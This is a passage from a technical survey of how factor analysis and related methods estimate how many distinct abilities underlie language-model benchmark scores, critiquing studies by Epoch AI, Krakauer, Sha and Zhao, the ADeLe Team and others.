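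Ilić and Gignac planned a model with a general factor and four group factors, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis kept one factor, yet a one-factor model fitted badly. They settled on a structure like Wright's, with a general factor for all twelve tests and a group factor for the six tests of knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The fit index was 0.984, but they had adjusted the model after seeing the data, which makes a good fit easier to reach.

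Ilić and Gignac's general factor leans towards mathematics, and its largest loading (0.96) is for a group of mathematics questions. The model has a separate group factor for what only the knowledge and reading tests share. Five of the other six tests are mathematical and have no group factor, so the model attributes much of what they share to the general factor. Wright's general size factor leaned towards limb length for a similar reason. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their narrow choice of tests, which included none of spatial ability, may have inflated the general factor.

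### Newer models and wider suites

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks. They wrote three prompts for each task and averaged the results, and had another language model grade the open-ended answers. To choose the number of factors, they combined the Kaiser–Guttman rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. This gave eight factors, which they assumed to be uncorrelated and called skills. The skills include general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

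The evidence is stronger for some of these skills than for others. Eight tasks have loadings of 0.79 to 0.88 on long-document comprehension. The largest positive loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task that loads positively on it. Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30% of the models left out, and the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. Leaving out one task at a time rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. The eight factors therefore don't depend on any single task or a handful of models, but eight may still be more than the data can support.

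Two studies from 2026 each find a single factor. One of them, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), uses scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, coding, long texts and work with software tools. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. Based on the squared loadings, the factor leaves 11% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores unexplained, compared with 41% for Humanity's Last Exam.

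Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with twelve benchmarks and 421 rows. Each row is a model at one reasoning setting, so one model can fill several rows. Only 96 rows have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Across those rows, the rank correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.79, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis retained one factor. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools, and their scores correlate with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. Zhu's result does not independently confirm that of Haznitrama and colleagues, because both studies use data from the same firm and share several benchmarks.

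Epoch AI used a different collection of benchmarks, which it sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. Epoch AI's description gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and once lists the two category medians in the opposite order.

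Individual correlations in this collection can be very uncertain, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The correlations also depend on the range of release dates. One benchmark in the set has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can vary more from test to test.

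### Epoch AI's two components

Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) examined what remains after the shared factor is removed, which correlations between pairs of benchmarks do not show. It used a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of 39 benchmarks. Burnham included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30.

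Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance. Seven benchmarks account for most of it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
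| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first saw a pattern of strength in agentic tasks, where a model acts through software over many steps, and weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is a contrast, like the one between skull and limbs in Wright's chickens. A high score means that a model is better at agentic tasks than at vision and mathematics, relative to its general level, so a model with a high score can still be good at mathematics.

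The score matrix had many gaps, and Burnham filled each one with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This could have affected both components. If one Claude model has an OSWorld score and a closely related one doesn't, the first model's score may help fill the gap, so one measurement partly counts twice. Differences between developers may then look more consistent than they are. Averages also lack the random scatter of real scores, which tends to make the shared factor look stronger. A fair parallel analysis would need random tables with the same gaps, filled in the same way.

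The component matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, which gives it some support beyond the statistics. Burnham treats the component as weak evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately.

### Whether general ability suppresses specialised abilities

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in AI models suppresses specialised intelligences, and that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Most of the scores come from developers' own reports, and more than half of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those scores.

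Krakauer then subtracted this component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and their mean was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which a model's gain in one ability reduces another.

However, removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. The five remainders for a model then add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. When the remainders all have the same variance, their mean correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is almost exactly Krakauer's −0.24.

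Removing the first component also produces negative correlations in the invented suite of mathematics and coding benchmarks, where no ability harms another. The remaining correlations are 0.09 within each group and −0.39 between the groups. Nine of the fifteen correlations are negative, and the mean of all fifteen is −1/(6 − 1), or −0.20.

After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. This may reflect two group factors, one for difficult reasoning and one for routine procedures. But the pattern comes from the remaining tenth of the variance among 19 models, and none of Krakauer's parallel analyses supported keeping a second component. When Krakauer removed only the trend with release date, all ten correlations stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Models that were unusually good at one test for their date therefore tended to be good at the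 others too, which is hard to reconcile with a trade-off.

The evidence for a decline in the general factor comes from separate analyses of successive periods, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure provides almost no evidence about the number of factors. By Sha and Zhao's formula, pure noise with four tests and four models has a participation ratio of about 2, and Krakauer's eigenvalues for this period give 1.9. Krakauer calls the result descriptive for this reason, but treats the earlier fall as real. That fall comes from comparing eight models with seven, and higher scores in the second period may also explain it, since they leave less room for models to differ on tests with a maximum of 100%. A narrower range of ability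 would lower the first component's share even if the abilities were related in the same way, as a narrower range of sizes did for the waterstriders compared with the turtles.

Krakauer also reports that the first component rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the data, and suggests that the meaning of general intelligence had changed. Removing that model from the full set rotates the component by 5.6 degrees. Even the much larger angles between Klingenberg's insect populations were not statistically significant.

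### Why the studies disagree about the number of factors

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, Hull method | Three correlated factors with 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with general and group factors | General factor with 65.6%, one group factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, Kaiser–Guttman rule and 85% threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors |
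| Epoch AI, correlations | At least 5 per pair | 17 | Rank correlations | Median of 0.73 |
| Epoch AI, components | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components, gaps filled | First component with about half, second borderline |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 39, of which 19 complete | 14, of which 5 in the main analysis | Principal components, parallel analysis | One component with 90% |
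| Zhu | 421 rows, of which 96 complete | 12 | Principal components, parallel analysis | One component with 79.4% |

The studies disagree partly because they use different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The 85% threshold that Maimon and colleagues used would have required at least two factors in the data of Haznitrama and colleagues, where the first factor explained 75% of the variance. The Kaiser–Guttman rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, does little to exclude chance factors in a table as wide as that of Maimon and colleagues. For pure noise with 60 models and 44 tasks, random matrix theory gives a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(44/60))², or 3.4, and about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues exceed 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this, but it can miss real group factors when a shared factor is strong. Zhu concludes that the number of additional factors depends as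 much on the rule as on the data.

The choice of tasks also affects how many factors a study finds, because a group factor is easier to detect when more tests share it. Both suites that gave several factors have many tasks of the same type, such as reading comprehension or summarisation. In the invented suite, the difference between mathematics and coding passed the Kaiser–Guttman rule only when each group had eight tests. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks, with no more than a few of any type.

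Percentages of variance from principal component analysis and factor analysis are not comparable. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.73, so a plain average of the tests accounts for about 75% of the variance, and the first principal component must account for at least that much. The general factor they found through factor analysis accounted for 65.6%. Krakauer's 90% comes from principal components, so part of the gap between the two studies is due to the difference in method.

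Maimon and colleagues argue that factor analysis is a better tool than principal component analysis. They compared the average of each model's eight factor scores with its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. Across 13 models, the rank correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.28 for the equivalent average of principal components. But a plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the eight factors as a summary of overall quality.

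Rotation can remove a general factor from the description without changing the fit. A factor model places each test in a space, and an analyst may rotate the axes of that space to make the loadings easier to interpret. In the invented suite, one choice of axes gives a general factor, on which every benchmark loads 0.86, and a contrast, on which the mathematics benchmarks load 0.23 and the coding benchmarks load −0.23. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated factors instead. The mathematics benchmarks then load 0.77 on the first and 0.44 on the second, and the coding benchmarks do the reverse. Both versions reproduce the same correlations, so finding eight uncorrelated skills does not rule out a strong shared factor that the rotation has divided among them.

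The researchers dealt with missing scores in different ways. Krakauer and Zhu used only models with complete results, which reduced 39 models to 19 and 421 rows to 96. These models are unlikely to be typical, because evaluators run new and expensive tests mainly on prominent models. Epoch AI kept more models by estimating the missing scores, so its data included scores that nobody had measured.

### Stable populations and varied tests

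In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), Lexin Zhou and colleagues, writing as the ADeLe Team, doubt that better statistics would settle the matter. They argue that factor analysis requires a stable population of test-takers and tests that cover the full range of relevant abilities, and that AI evaluation rarely meets these conditions. Psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests for people, whose abilities have a fairly constant structure, whereas AI models change with every generation.

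The argument about populations follows from the fact that factor analysis can find a factor only if test-takers differ on it. Chickens depend on having two legs, but counting the legs of Wright's chickens would not have produced a factor, because they all had the same number. Similarly, an ability that all models of a generation have, or all lack, contributes no variance. The models that Burnell and colleagues studied would probably all have scored near zero on operating a computer, so their data could not have contained a factor for it.

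Other results support both parts of the objection. Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models, then used those factors to reconstruct the scores of newer models. The average squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. They still think the factor structure stayed the same and the newer models moved within it, but the larger errors are also consistent with a structure that had begun to change.

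Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a suite with many such puzzles might well have needed more than one factor to explain its scores.

These studies' factor counts conflict less than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They offer the counts as evidence that the preconditions are missing, because Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić found one and Epoch AI found two. But they cite the 2023 preprint of Ilić's study, and the version published in 2024 has a group factor as well as the general one. Burnham considered Epoch AI's second component borderline. Different rules for counting factors can also produce different counts from the same data.

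A one-factor model does not require even performance, because each benchmark also has variance that the shared factor does not explain. For Humanity's Last Exam, this was 41% of the variance. This answers the objection that it is inconsistent to credit models with one to three abilities while describing them as "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others. A more serious difficulty is that a factor count describes one set of models on one set of tests. Zhou and colleagues propose defining 18 abilities in advance and rating how much of each a question demands, so that the list of abilities does not depend on which models take the test.

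### Overlap and cause

If scores are roughly normally distributed, Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks means that two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. The figure is about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories. It is lower for models of similar ability, which are often the ones a buyer wants to compare.

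Benchmark scores could be correlated across models for several reasons. One underlying ability might improve every score, or developers might train each new model separately for every kind of test. Biologists can weigh an animal or change its diet to investigate whether body size explains the correlations between body measurements, but a table of benchmark totals contains no comparable measurement or experiment.

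Researchers who want to infer causes from tables of benchmark scores have to add information or assumptions. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* covers more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and proposes a causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. The analysis assumes linear relationships and accounts for the base model each model was built from. Models with the same base inherit its strengths and weaknesses, and if the analysis ignored this, the inherited pattern could look like an effect of one ability on another.

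## Studies that analyse individual test questions

A benchmark total is an average over many questions, so it can hide large differences between models. If two models each pass 50 of 100 questions but none of the same ones, their totals are identical even though their rows in a table of passes and failures are exact opposites. Such a table can therefore contain dimensions that the totals do not.

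In *BenchScope* (March 2026), Sha and Zhao computed the participation ratio for 22 score matrices covering more than 8,400 model evaluations. Most of the larger matrices record whether a model passed or failed each question.

### How BenchScope works

Sha and Zhao start with a table that has a 1 for every pass and a 0 for every failure, then subtract each question's pass rate from its results. If 80% of models pass a question, a pass becomes 0.2 and a failure becomes −0.8. Without this step, the largest component would mostly show that some questions are easier than others for every model.

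They then apply singular value decomposition to the centred table, which gives the same components as a principal component analysis of the covariances between questions. They use the squared singular values as the eigenvalues in the participation ratio. Because the method uses covariances, questions that divide the models evenly count most. A question that half the models pass has about five times the variance of one that 95% pass.

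The last step is to compare the results with random data of the same shape. Sha and Zhao had results for 134 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix 500 real software issues. Random passes and failures in a table of that size would give a ratio of about 106, whereas the observed ratio is 7.9. This gap shows that the results are correlated, but a single shared factor could cause that correlation. To find out how many components exceed chance, Sha and Zhao also shuffle the results 100 times and compare the components one by one, as in parallel analysis.

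### Results for 22 benchmarks

| Benchmark | Scores analysed | Models | Participation ratio | Share of first component | Ratio as % of random value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, instruct | 1,140 questions | 126 | 33.0 | 15% | 29% |
| BigCodeBench, complete | 1,140 questions | 153 | 28.9 | 17% | 21% |
| BigCodeBench, hard complete | 148 questions | 199 | 18.5 | 21% | 22% |
| BigCodeBench, hard instruct | 148 questions | 173 | 18.3 | 20% | 23% |
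| SWE-bench Verified | 500 questions | 134 | 7.9 | 34% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 questions | 47 | 6.8 | 36% | 15% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 questions | 52 | 6.2 | 37% | 13% |
| LiveBench | 494 questions | 195 | 5.9 | 34% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Test | 1,839 questions | 24 | 3.8 | 50% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 299 questions | 84 | 3.7 | 52% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 301 questions | 13 | 2.9 | 58% | 23% |
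| SWE-bench Multimodal | 301 questions | 12 | 2.0 | 70% | 17% |
| Berkeley Function Calling | 1,000 questions | 109 | 1.5 | 81% | 2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, subtasks | 43 group scores | 188 | 4.5 | 41% | 13% |
| BBH | 24 group scores | 188 | 4.4 | 42% | 21% |
| MuSR | 3 group scores | 188 | 2.4 | 49% | 81% |
| AgentBench | 5 group scores | 25 | 2.2 | 60% | 53% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, totals | 6 benchmark totals | 4,576 | 1.7 | 76% | 28% |
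| GPQA | 3 group scores | 188 | 1.4 | 83% | 47% |
| MATH | 7 group scores | 188 | 1.3 | 89% | 19% |
| GAIA | 3 group scores | 3,098 | 1.2 | 91% | 40% |
| EvalPlus | 4 group scores | 125 | 1.2 | 91% | 31% |

Only thirteen of the matrices cover individual questions. Seven of the other nine have at most seven rows, so their ratios could not have been high. The benchmarks also overlap, since four are versions of BigCodeBench and five are versions of SWE-bench.

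The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by six benchmark totals, which have a ratio of 1.7. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96, and dropping MMLU-Pro changes the ratio by less than 0.02. Dropping IFEval, a test of instruction following, changes it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. The higher ratio for the 43 subtasks comes from a much smaller set of models, in which some correlations change sign.

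A more varied suite can have a much higher ratio. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data for 49 frontier models on 31 benchmarks, including tests of agents, images and writing, and reports a ratio of 7.12. This corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.33 between benchmarks, far below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found. Frontier models differ less in overall ability than models in general, which probably weakens the correlations.

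MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in fourteen subjects. Its ratio is 6.8 for single questions but only 1.1 for the fourteen subject scores, which correlate at 0.95 on average. Averaging can explain the difference. A ratio of 6.8 implies that two questions typically correlate at about 0.38. If the correlation is 0.38 within a subject and 0.36 between subjects, averaging about 875 questions per subject almost cancels out what is specific to each question, and the subject scores correlate at about 0.36 / 0.38, or 0.95. Most of the extra dimensions would then come from single questions, including lucky and unlucky answers, rather than from differences between subjects.

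The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models call software functions correctly. Sha and Zhao grouped its 20 categories by their correlations and found seven clusters, one of which contains simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. Across individual questions, the ratio is only 1.5. The second component accounts for 26% of the variance between categories but 5% of the variance between questions, perhaps because a category analysis gives a small, unusual category as much weight as a large one. Sha and Zhao warn that category scores inflate the number of dimensions, but in MMLU-Pro they reduce it.

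BigCodeBench consists of practical programming tasks. In the version with a ratio of 29, eight components exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled data, the eighth by only 3%. Sha and Zhao also split the models into random halves 50 times. The mean correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 for all later ones. Sha and Zhao conclude that two or three components recur, although these figures support two at most. The second component separates models specialised in code from general-purpose models.

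This split-sample test may be too strict for the smaller components. The fourth and sixth explain 1.5% and 1.4% of the variance. When components explain nearly equal shares, their axes can rotate into one another from sample to sample, even if the space they span stays the same.

### Why passes and failures inflate the count

Pass-or-fail results can produce several components even when there is only one ability. Suppose a model passes every question below its level and fails every question above it, and that pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An easy question separates only the weakest models from the rest, and a hard one only the strongest, so a question that 90% of models pass and one that 10% pass correlate at 0.11. With many questions and models, the first component holds 61% of the variance, and the second, which contrasts easy questions with hard ones, holds 15%. The participation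 ratio is 2.5.

Scoring answers as pass or fail loses information even when questions are equally difficult. If the underlying performances on two questions correlate at 0.73 and half the models pass each one, the passes and failures correlate at only 0.52. On a large test of such questions, this raises the participation ratio from about 1.9 to 3.7. A tetrachoric correlation corrects for the loss by using the observed passes and failures to estimate how strongly the underlying performances correlate, assuming they are normally distributed. With this correction, the participation ratios fell by 41% to 51%. BigCodeBench's, for example, fell from 29 to about 16.

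Shuffling destroys all the correlations, including those that a single ability produces, so it doesn't remove the contrast between easy and hard questions. Some of BigCodeBench's eight components may therefore reflect difficulty. Item response theory avoids much of this problem by modelling the chance that a test-taker of given ability passes a question of given difficulty. Sha and Zhao's item response analysis gave 2 to 5 factors, while parallel analysis gave 3 to 9.

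### Why topic labels are a poor guide

The participation ratio depends on which models pass each question, not on the question's topic. If the models that are good at physics are also good at history, dividing a test into physics and history adds no dimension. Questions on one topic can also divide the models in many ways. In BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that use pandas, a data analysis library, had a ratio of about 18, while 100 tasks from seven libraries had a ratio of about 19.

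Sha and Zhao found that shared libraries, difficulty and length of solution together explained only 10.6% of the variation in correlations between tasks. They attribute the rest to the tasks' logical structure, which they did not measure. Some of it must be chance, because with 153 models the correlation between two unrelated tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the observed correlations average only 0.13 in absolute value.

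The evidence across benchmarks is weaker than these examples suggest. Among twelve benchmarks with published categories, the rank correlation between the number of categories and the participation ratio was −0.04, but it was +0.96 without BigCodeBench. Sha and Zhao accept that such an unstable result cannot show whether category counts are useful in general.

### Whether the participation ratio is an upper bound

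Sha and Zhao describe the ratio as an upper bound. To support this, they simulated 100 models with 1 to 20 abilities answering 500 pass-or-fail questions, and the ratio was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of abilities. However, their results for real benchmarks include a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Participation ratio | Parallel analysis | Kaiser–Guttman rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
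| LiveCodeBench | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench, complete | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

The function-calling test has a ratio of 1.5, yet parallel analysis keeps three components. The ratio is low because the components are very unequal. If the first component accounts for a share s of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/s². For the function-calling test, s is 0.81 and the limit is 1.52. This is also why the invented suite has a ratio below 2 despite its two abilities. Any suite whose first component accounts for more than 71% of the variance will have a ratio below 2, however many group factors it has.

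Pass-or-fail scoring raises the ratio and a strong shared factor lowers it, so the ratio is not a reliable upper or lower bound. It also tends to rise with the number of models. BigCodeBench's ratio is 7 with ten models and 29 with 153, and MMLU-Pro's is 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 in a separate set of 118. Sha and Zhao call a ratio a lower bound if it is still rising as models are added, or if the matrix has very few rows.

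Comparisons between benchmarks are more dependable. When Sha and Zhao cut six benchmarks to 300 questions and 50 models each, the order of the benchmarks by ratio did not change. The ratio was 19.7 for BigCodeBench, 7.5 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 for the function-calling test.

### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) sets out the scales behind the ADeLe Team's proposal to define 18 abilities in advance.

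Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other is the question's volume. A question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it requires no more mathematical ability.

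Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. Every level has a written description and three example questions. In one classic puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. They report good agreement between the model's ratings and human ones.

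One method measures a model's abilities by plotting its success rate against the demand level on each ability scale and summarising each curve as an ability level. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method would predict failure, because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2. By contrast, an ordinary factor model adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

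Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length did better on the quantitative, logical and social scales. The researchers also used the question ratings to train a separate predictor for each model. Given a random question that the model passed and a random one that it failed, the predictor gives the passed question the higher chance of success about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For questions from new kinds of task, the ADeLe Team's figures average 80%.

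The number 18 is a design choice, and the results don't show that models have 18 independent abilities. With 15 models, the ability levels can vary in at most 14 independent dimensions, and the real number may be much lower. A biologist who chose 18 bones from an anatomy textbook would still find that most were longer in larger bodies. Zhou and colleagues report "moderate correlations" between the demands of questions, not between the abilities of models. The ADeLe Team considers the initial choice of abilities relatively unimportant if researchers then test which ones predict performance.

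The scales can also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the claimed and measured abilities for 14 benchmarks. The best match was 40%, for the science test SciBench, and nine benchmarks had no match. A benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it has enough questions at every level of that ability, so a law school admission test can require logical reasoning without counting as a measure of it.

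### Human tests given to language models

Zhou and colleagues adapted their abilities partly from human psychology, but left out some they consider uninformative about AI, such as processing speed. Other researchers give models complete human tests. *Position* (2025) objects that the loadings for such tests come from human data. Unless researchers check the loadings again in language models, a model's score on a test of a human trait may not measure that trait.

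A study of personality questionnaires supports the objection. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the factors behind people's answers to two questionnaires with those behind the answers of three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have those traits.

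*Personality Without Persons?* examines language models' answers to tests of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe human personality. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, which leaves little for a factor analysis of models to explain. Training models to behave well also shifted their answers towards socially desirable traits, and a general tendency to give approved answers could make separate traits look like one.

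*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) compares people's answers to four questionnaires with those of language models playing survey respondents. On all four, the general factor accounted for a larger share of the variance common to the questions in the models' answers than in people's, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. The models' answers were therefore closer to varying along a single dimension than people's were.

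The human structure did survive in a questionnaire about work performance. In another, about engagement at work, the models' loadings had an average similarity of 0.859 to the human ones, where 1 means identical patterns. But chance alone gave 0.764, and chance could explain the fairly high similarities of ten models.

Tests of knowledge and reasoning allow a more direct comparison, because each question has a correct answer. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, compares six chatbots with 931 students on the same 22-question chemistry test. The average pass rates were similar, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the rates on individual questions differed. On one question, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot attempts were correct. On another, 78% of students and 37% of chatbot attempts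 were correct.

Zeinfeld and colleagues allowed for overall ability by comparing students and chatbots with similar scores on the remaining questions. In a regression analysis, the two groups still had clearly different chances of success on 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of 40 questions from a university entrance exam. Each of the six chatbots made 20 attempts. Repeated attempts by the same chatbot share its strengths and weaknesses, so these results cannot establish which questions would be unusually easy or hard for chatbots in general.

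## How the choice of models changes the number of factors

The factors found in a score matrix depend on which models it includes as well as which tests. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test tend to rise together across all 4,576 models, but in a subset of 188 models, higher scores on one test go with lower scores on the other. A factor analysis of the subset could easily find factors that the whole leaderboard appears to lack.

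### Pooling models of different sizes and dates

Biologists distinguish variation due to growth from variation among adults and among species, and they avoid mixing young animals with adults. Almost every part of the body is larger in an adult than in an infant, so in a mixed sample all the measurements will correlate, even those that vary independently among adults. A table of benchmark scores that mixes small and large models, or old and new ones, has the same problem.

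Suppose a table has equal numbers of old and new models, and two benchmarks correlate at r within each generation. If the new models are on average d standard deviations ahead on both benchmarks, the correlation in the pooled table is

(r + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

The gap between the generations adds d²/4 to the variance of each benchmark and the same amount to the covariance of each pair. With r = 0 and d = 3, the pooled correlation is 0.69, even though the benchmarks are uncorrelated within each generation. Six such benchmarks would have a participation ratio of 6 in each generation and 1.8 in the pooled table.

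Epoch AI cautions readers about its own correlations because "models separated by years differ on almost any task". The gap in dates between models helps explain some of the high correlations for FrontierMath and for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete.

Pooling can also create a component that mainly reflects when models were released. Sha and Zhao found that the second component in results from SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing software issues, separates pre-2025 agents from later ones. Given one agent from each period, ranking them by this component puts them in the right order 97% of the time. Sha and Zhao attribute this to a change in how agents navigate a codebase, not to overall ability. The component might not appear in an analysis of 2025 agents alone. Similarly, Epoch AI's borderline second component has Claude models at one end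 and OpenAI models at the other, so it might disappear if the analysis included only one developer's models.

### MATH and MuSR

The two tests whose correlation changes sign on the Open LLM Leaderboard are MATH and MuSR. MATH here means the hardest level of a set of competition problems, and MuSR requires several steps of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. The 188 models are those with public scores on the leaderboard's subtasks, and well-known models are over-represented among them.

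| Models | Rank correlation of MATH and MuSR | After controlling for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard (4,576 models, 3,502 with known size) | about 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Curated subset (188 models) | −0.635 | −0.625 |

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size in their introduction, but the reversal remains after controlling for size. Size could produce a reversal this large. By the formula for pooled groups, two groups in which the tests correlate at −0.64 would have a combined correlation of +0.5 if their averages were three standard deviations apart on both tests. If this were the explanation, controlling for size would make the correlation in the full leaderboard negative, but it is still 0.32. The gap between the correlations in the two sets of models shrinks only from about 1.14 to 0.95. The correlation is also positive in all seven groups into which Sha and Zhao divided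 the leaderboard by model family, openness or size.

Later in the paper, Sha and Zhao accept that selection or training style probably plays a part, since the correlation in the subset hardly changes when they control for size. The correlation was −0.68 among the subset's 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and −0.30 among its 50 larger models. Controlling for size strengthened some other negative correlations. The one between MuSR and IFEval, the test of instruction following, went from −0.31 to −0.61. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which had partly hidden the negative relationship.

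Selection alone can turn a positive correlation negative. If scores on two tests are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5 across 4,576 models, keeping only the 188 models with the highest combined scores lowers the correlation to about −0.4. This happens because a model with a modest score on one test needs a very high score on the other to qualify. The real subset did not come from such a strict rule, but models often become well known because of high scores.

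There is also some evidence that training style matters. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark to data from the same leaderboard, then estimated how these factors vary with model size and type of training. Models with a chat template, a fixed format for conversations that usually accompanies instruction tuning, were 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor and 0.29 units higher on the MATH factor. Five other categories, including merged models and models with no training beyond the initial stage, had the opposite pattern. A sample that mixes these types could therefore have a negative correlation between MATH and MuSR once general ability is held constant.

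This explanation is still uncertain. The estimate for chat templates and MuSR varied considerably between analyses, with a reliability of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hardy and colleagues also caution against reading their estimates as causal, because they come from existing models and from labels of unknown quality. A direct test of this explanation would compare the mix of training types in the 188 models with the mix in the full leaderboard.

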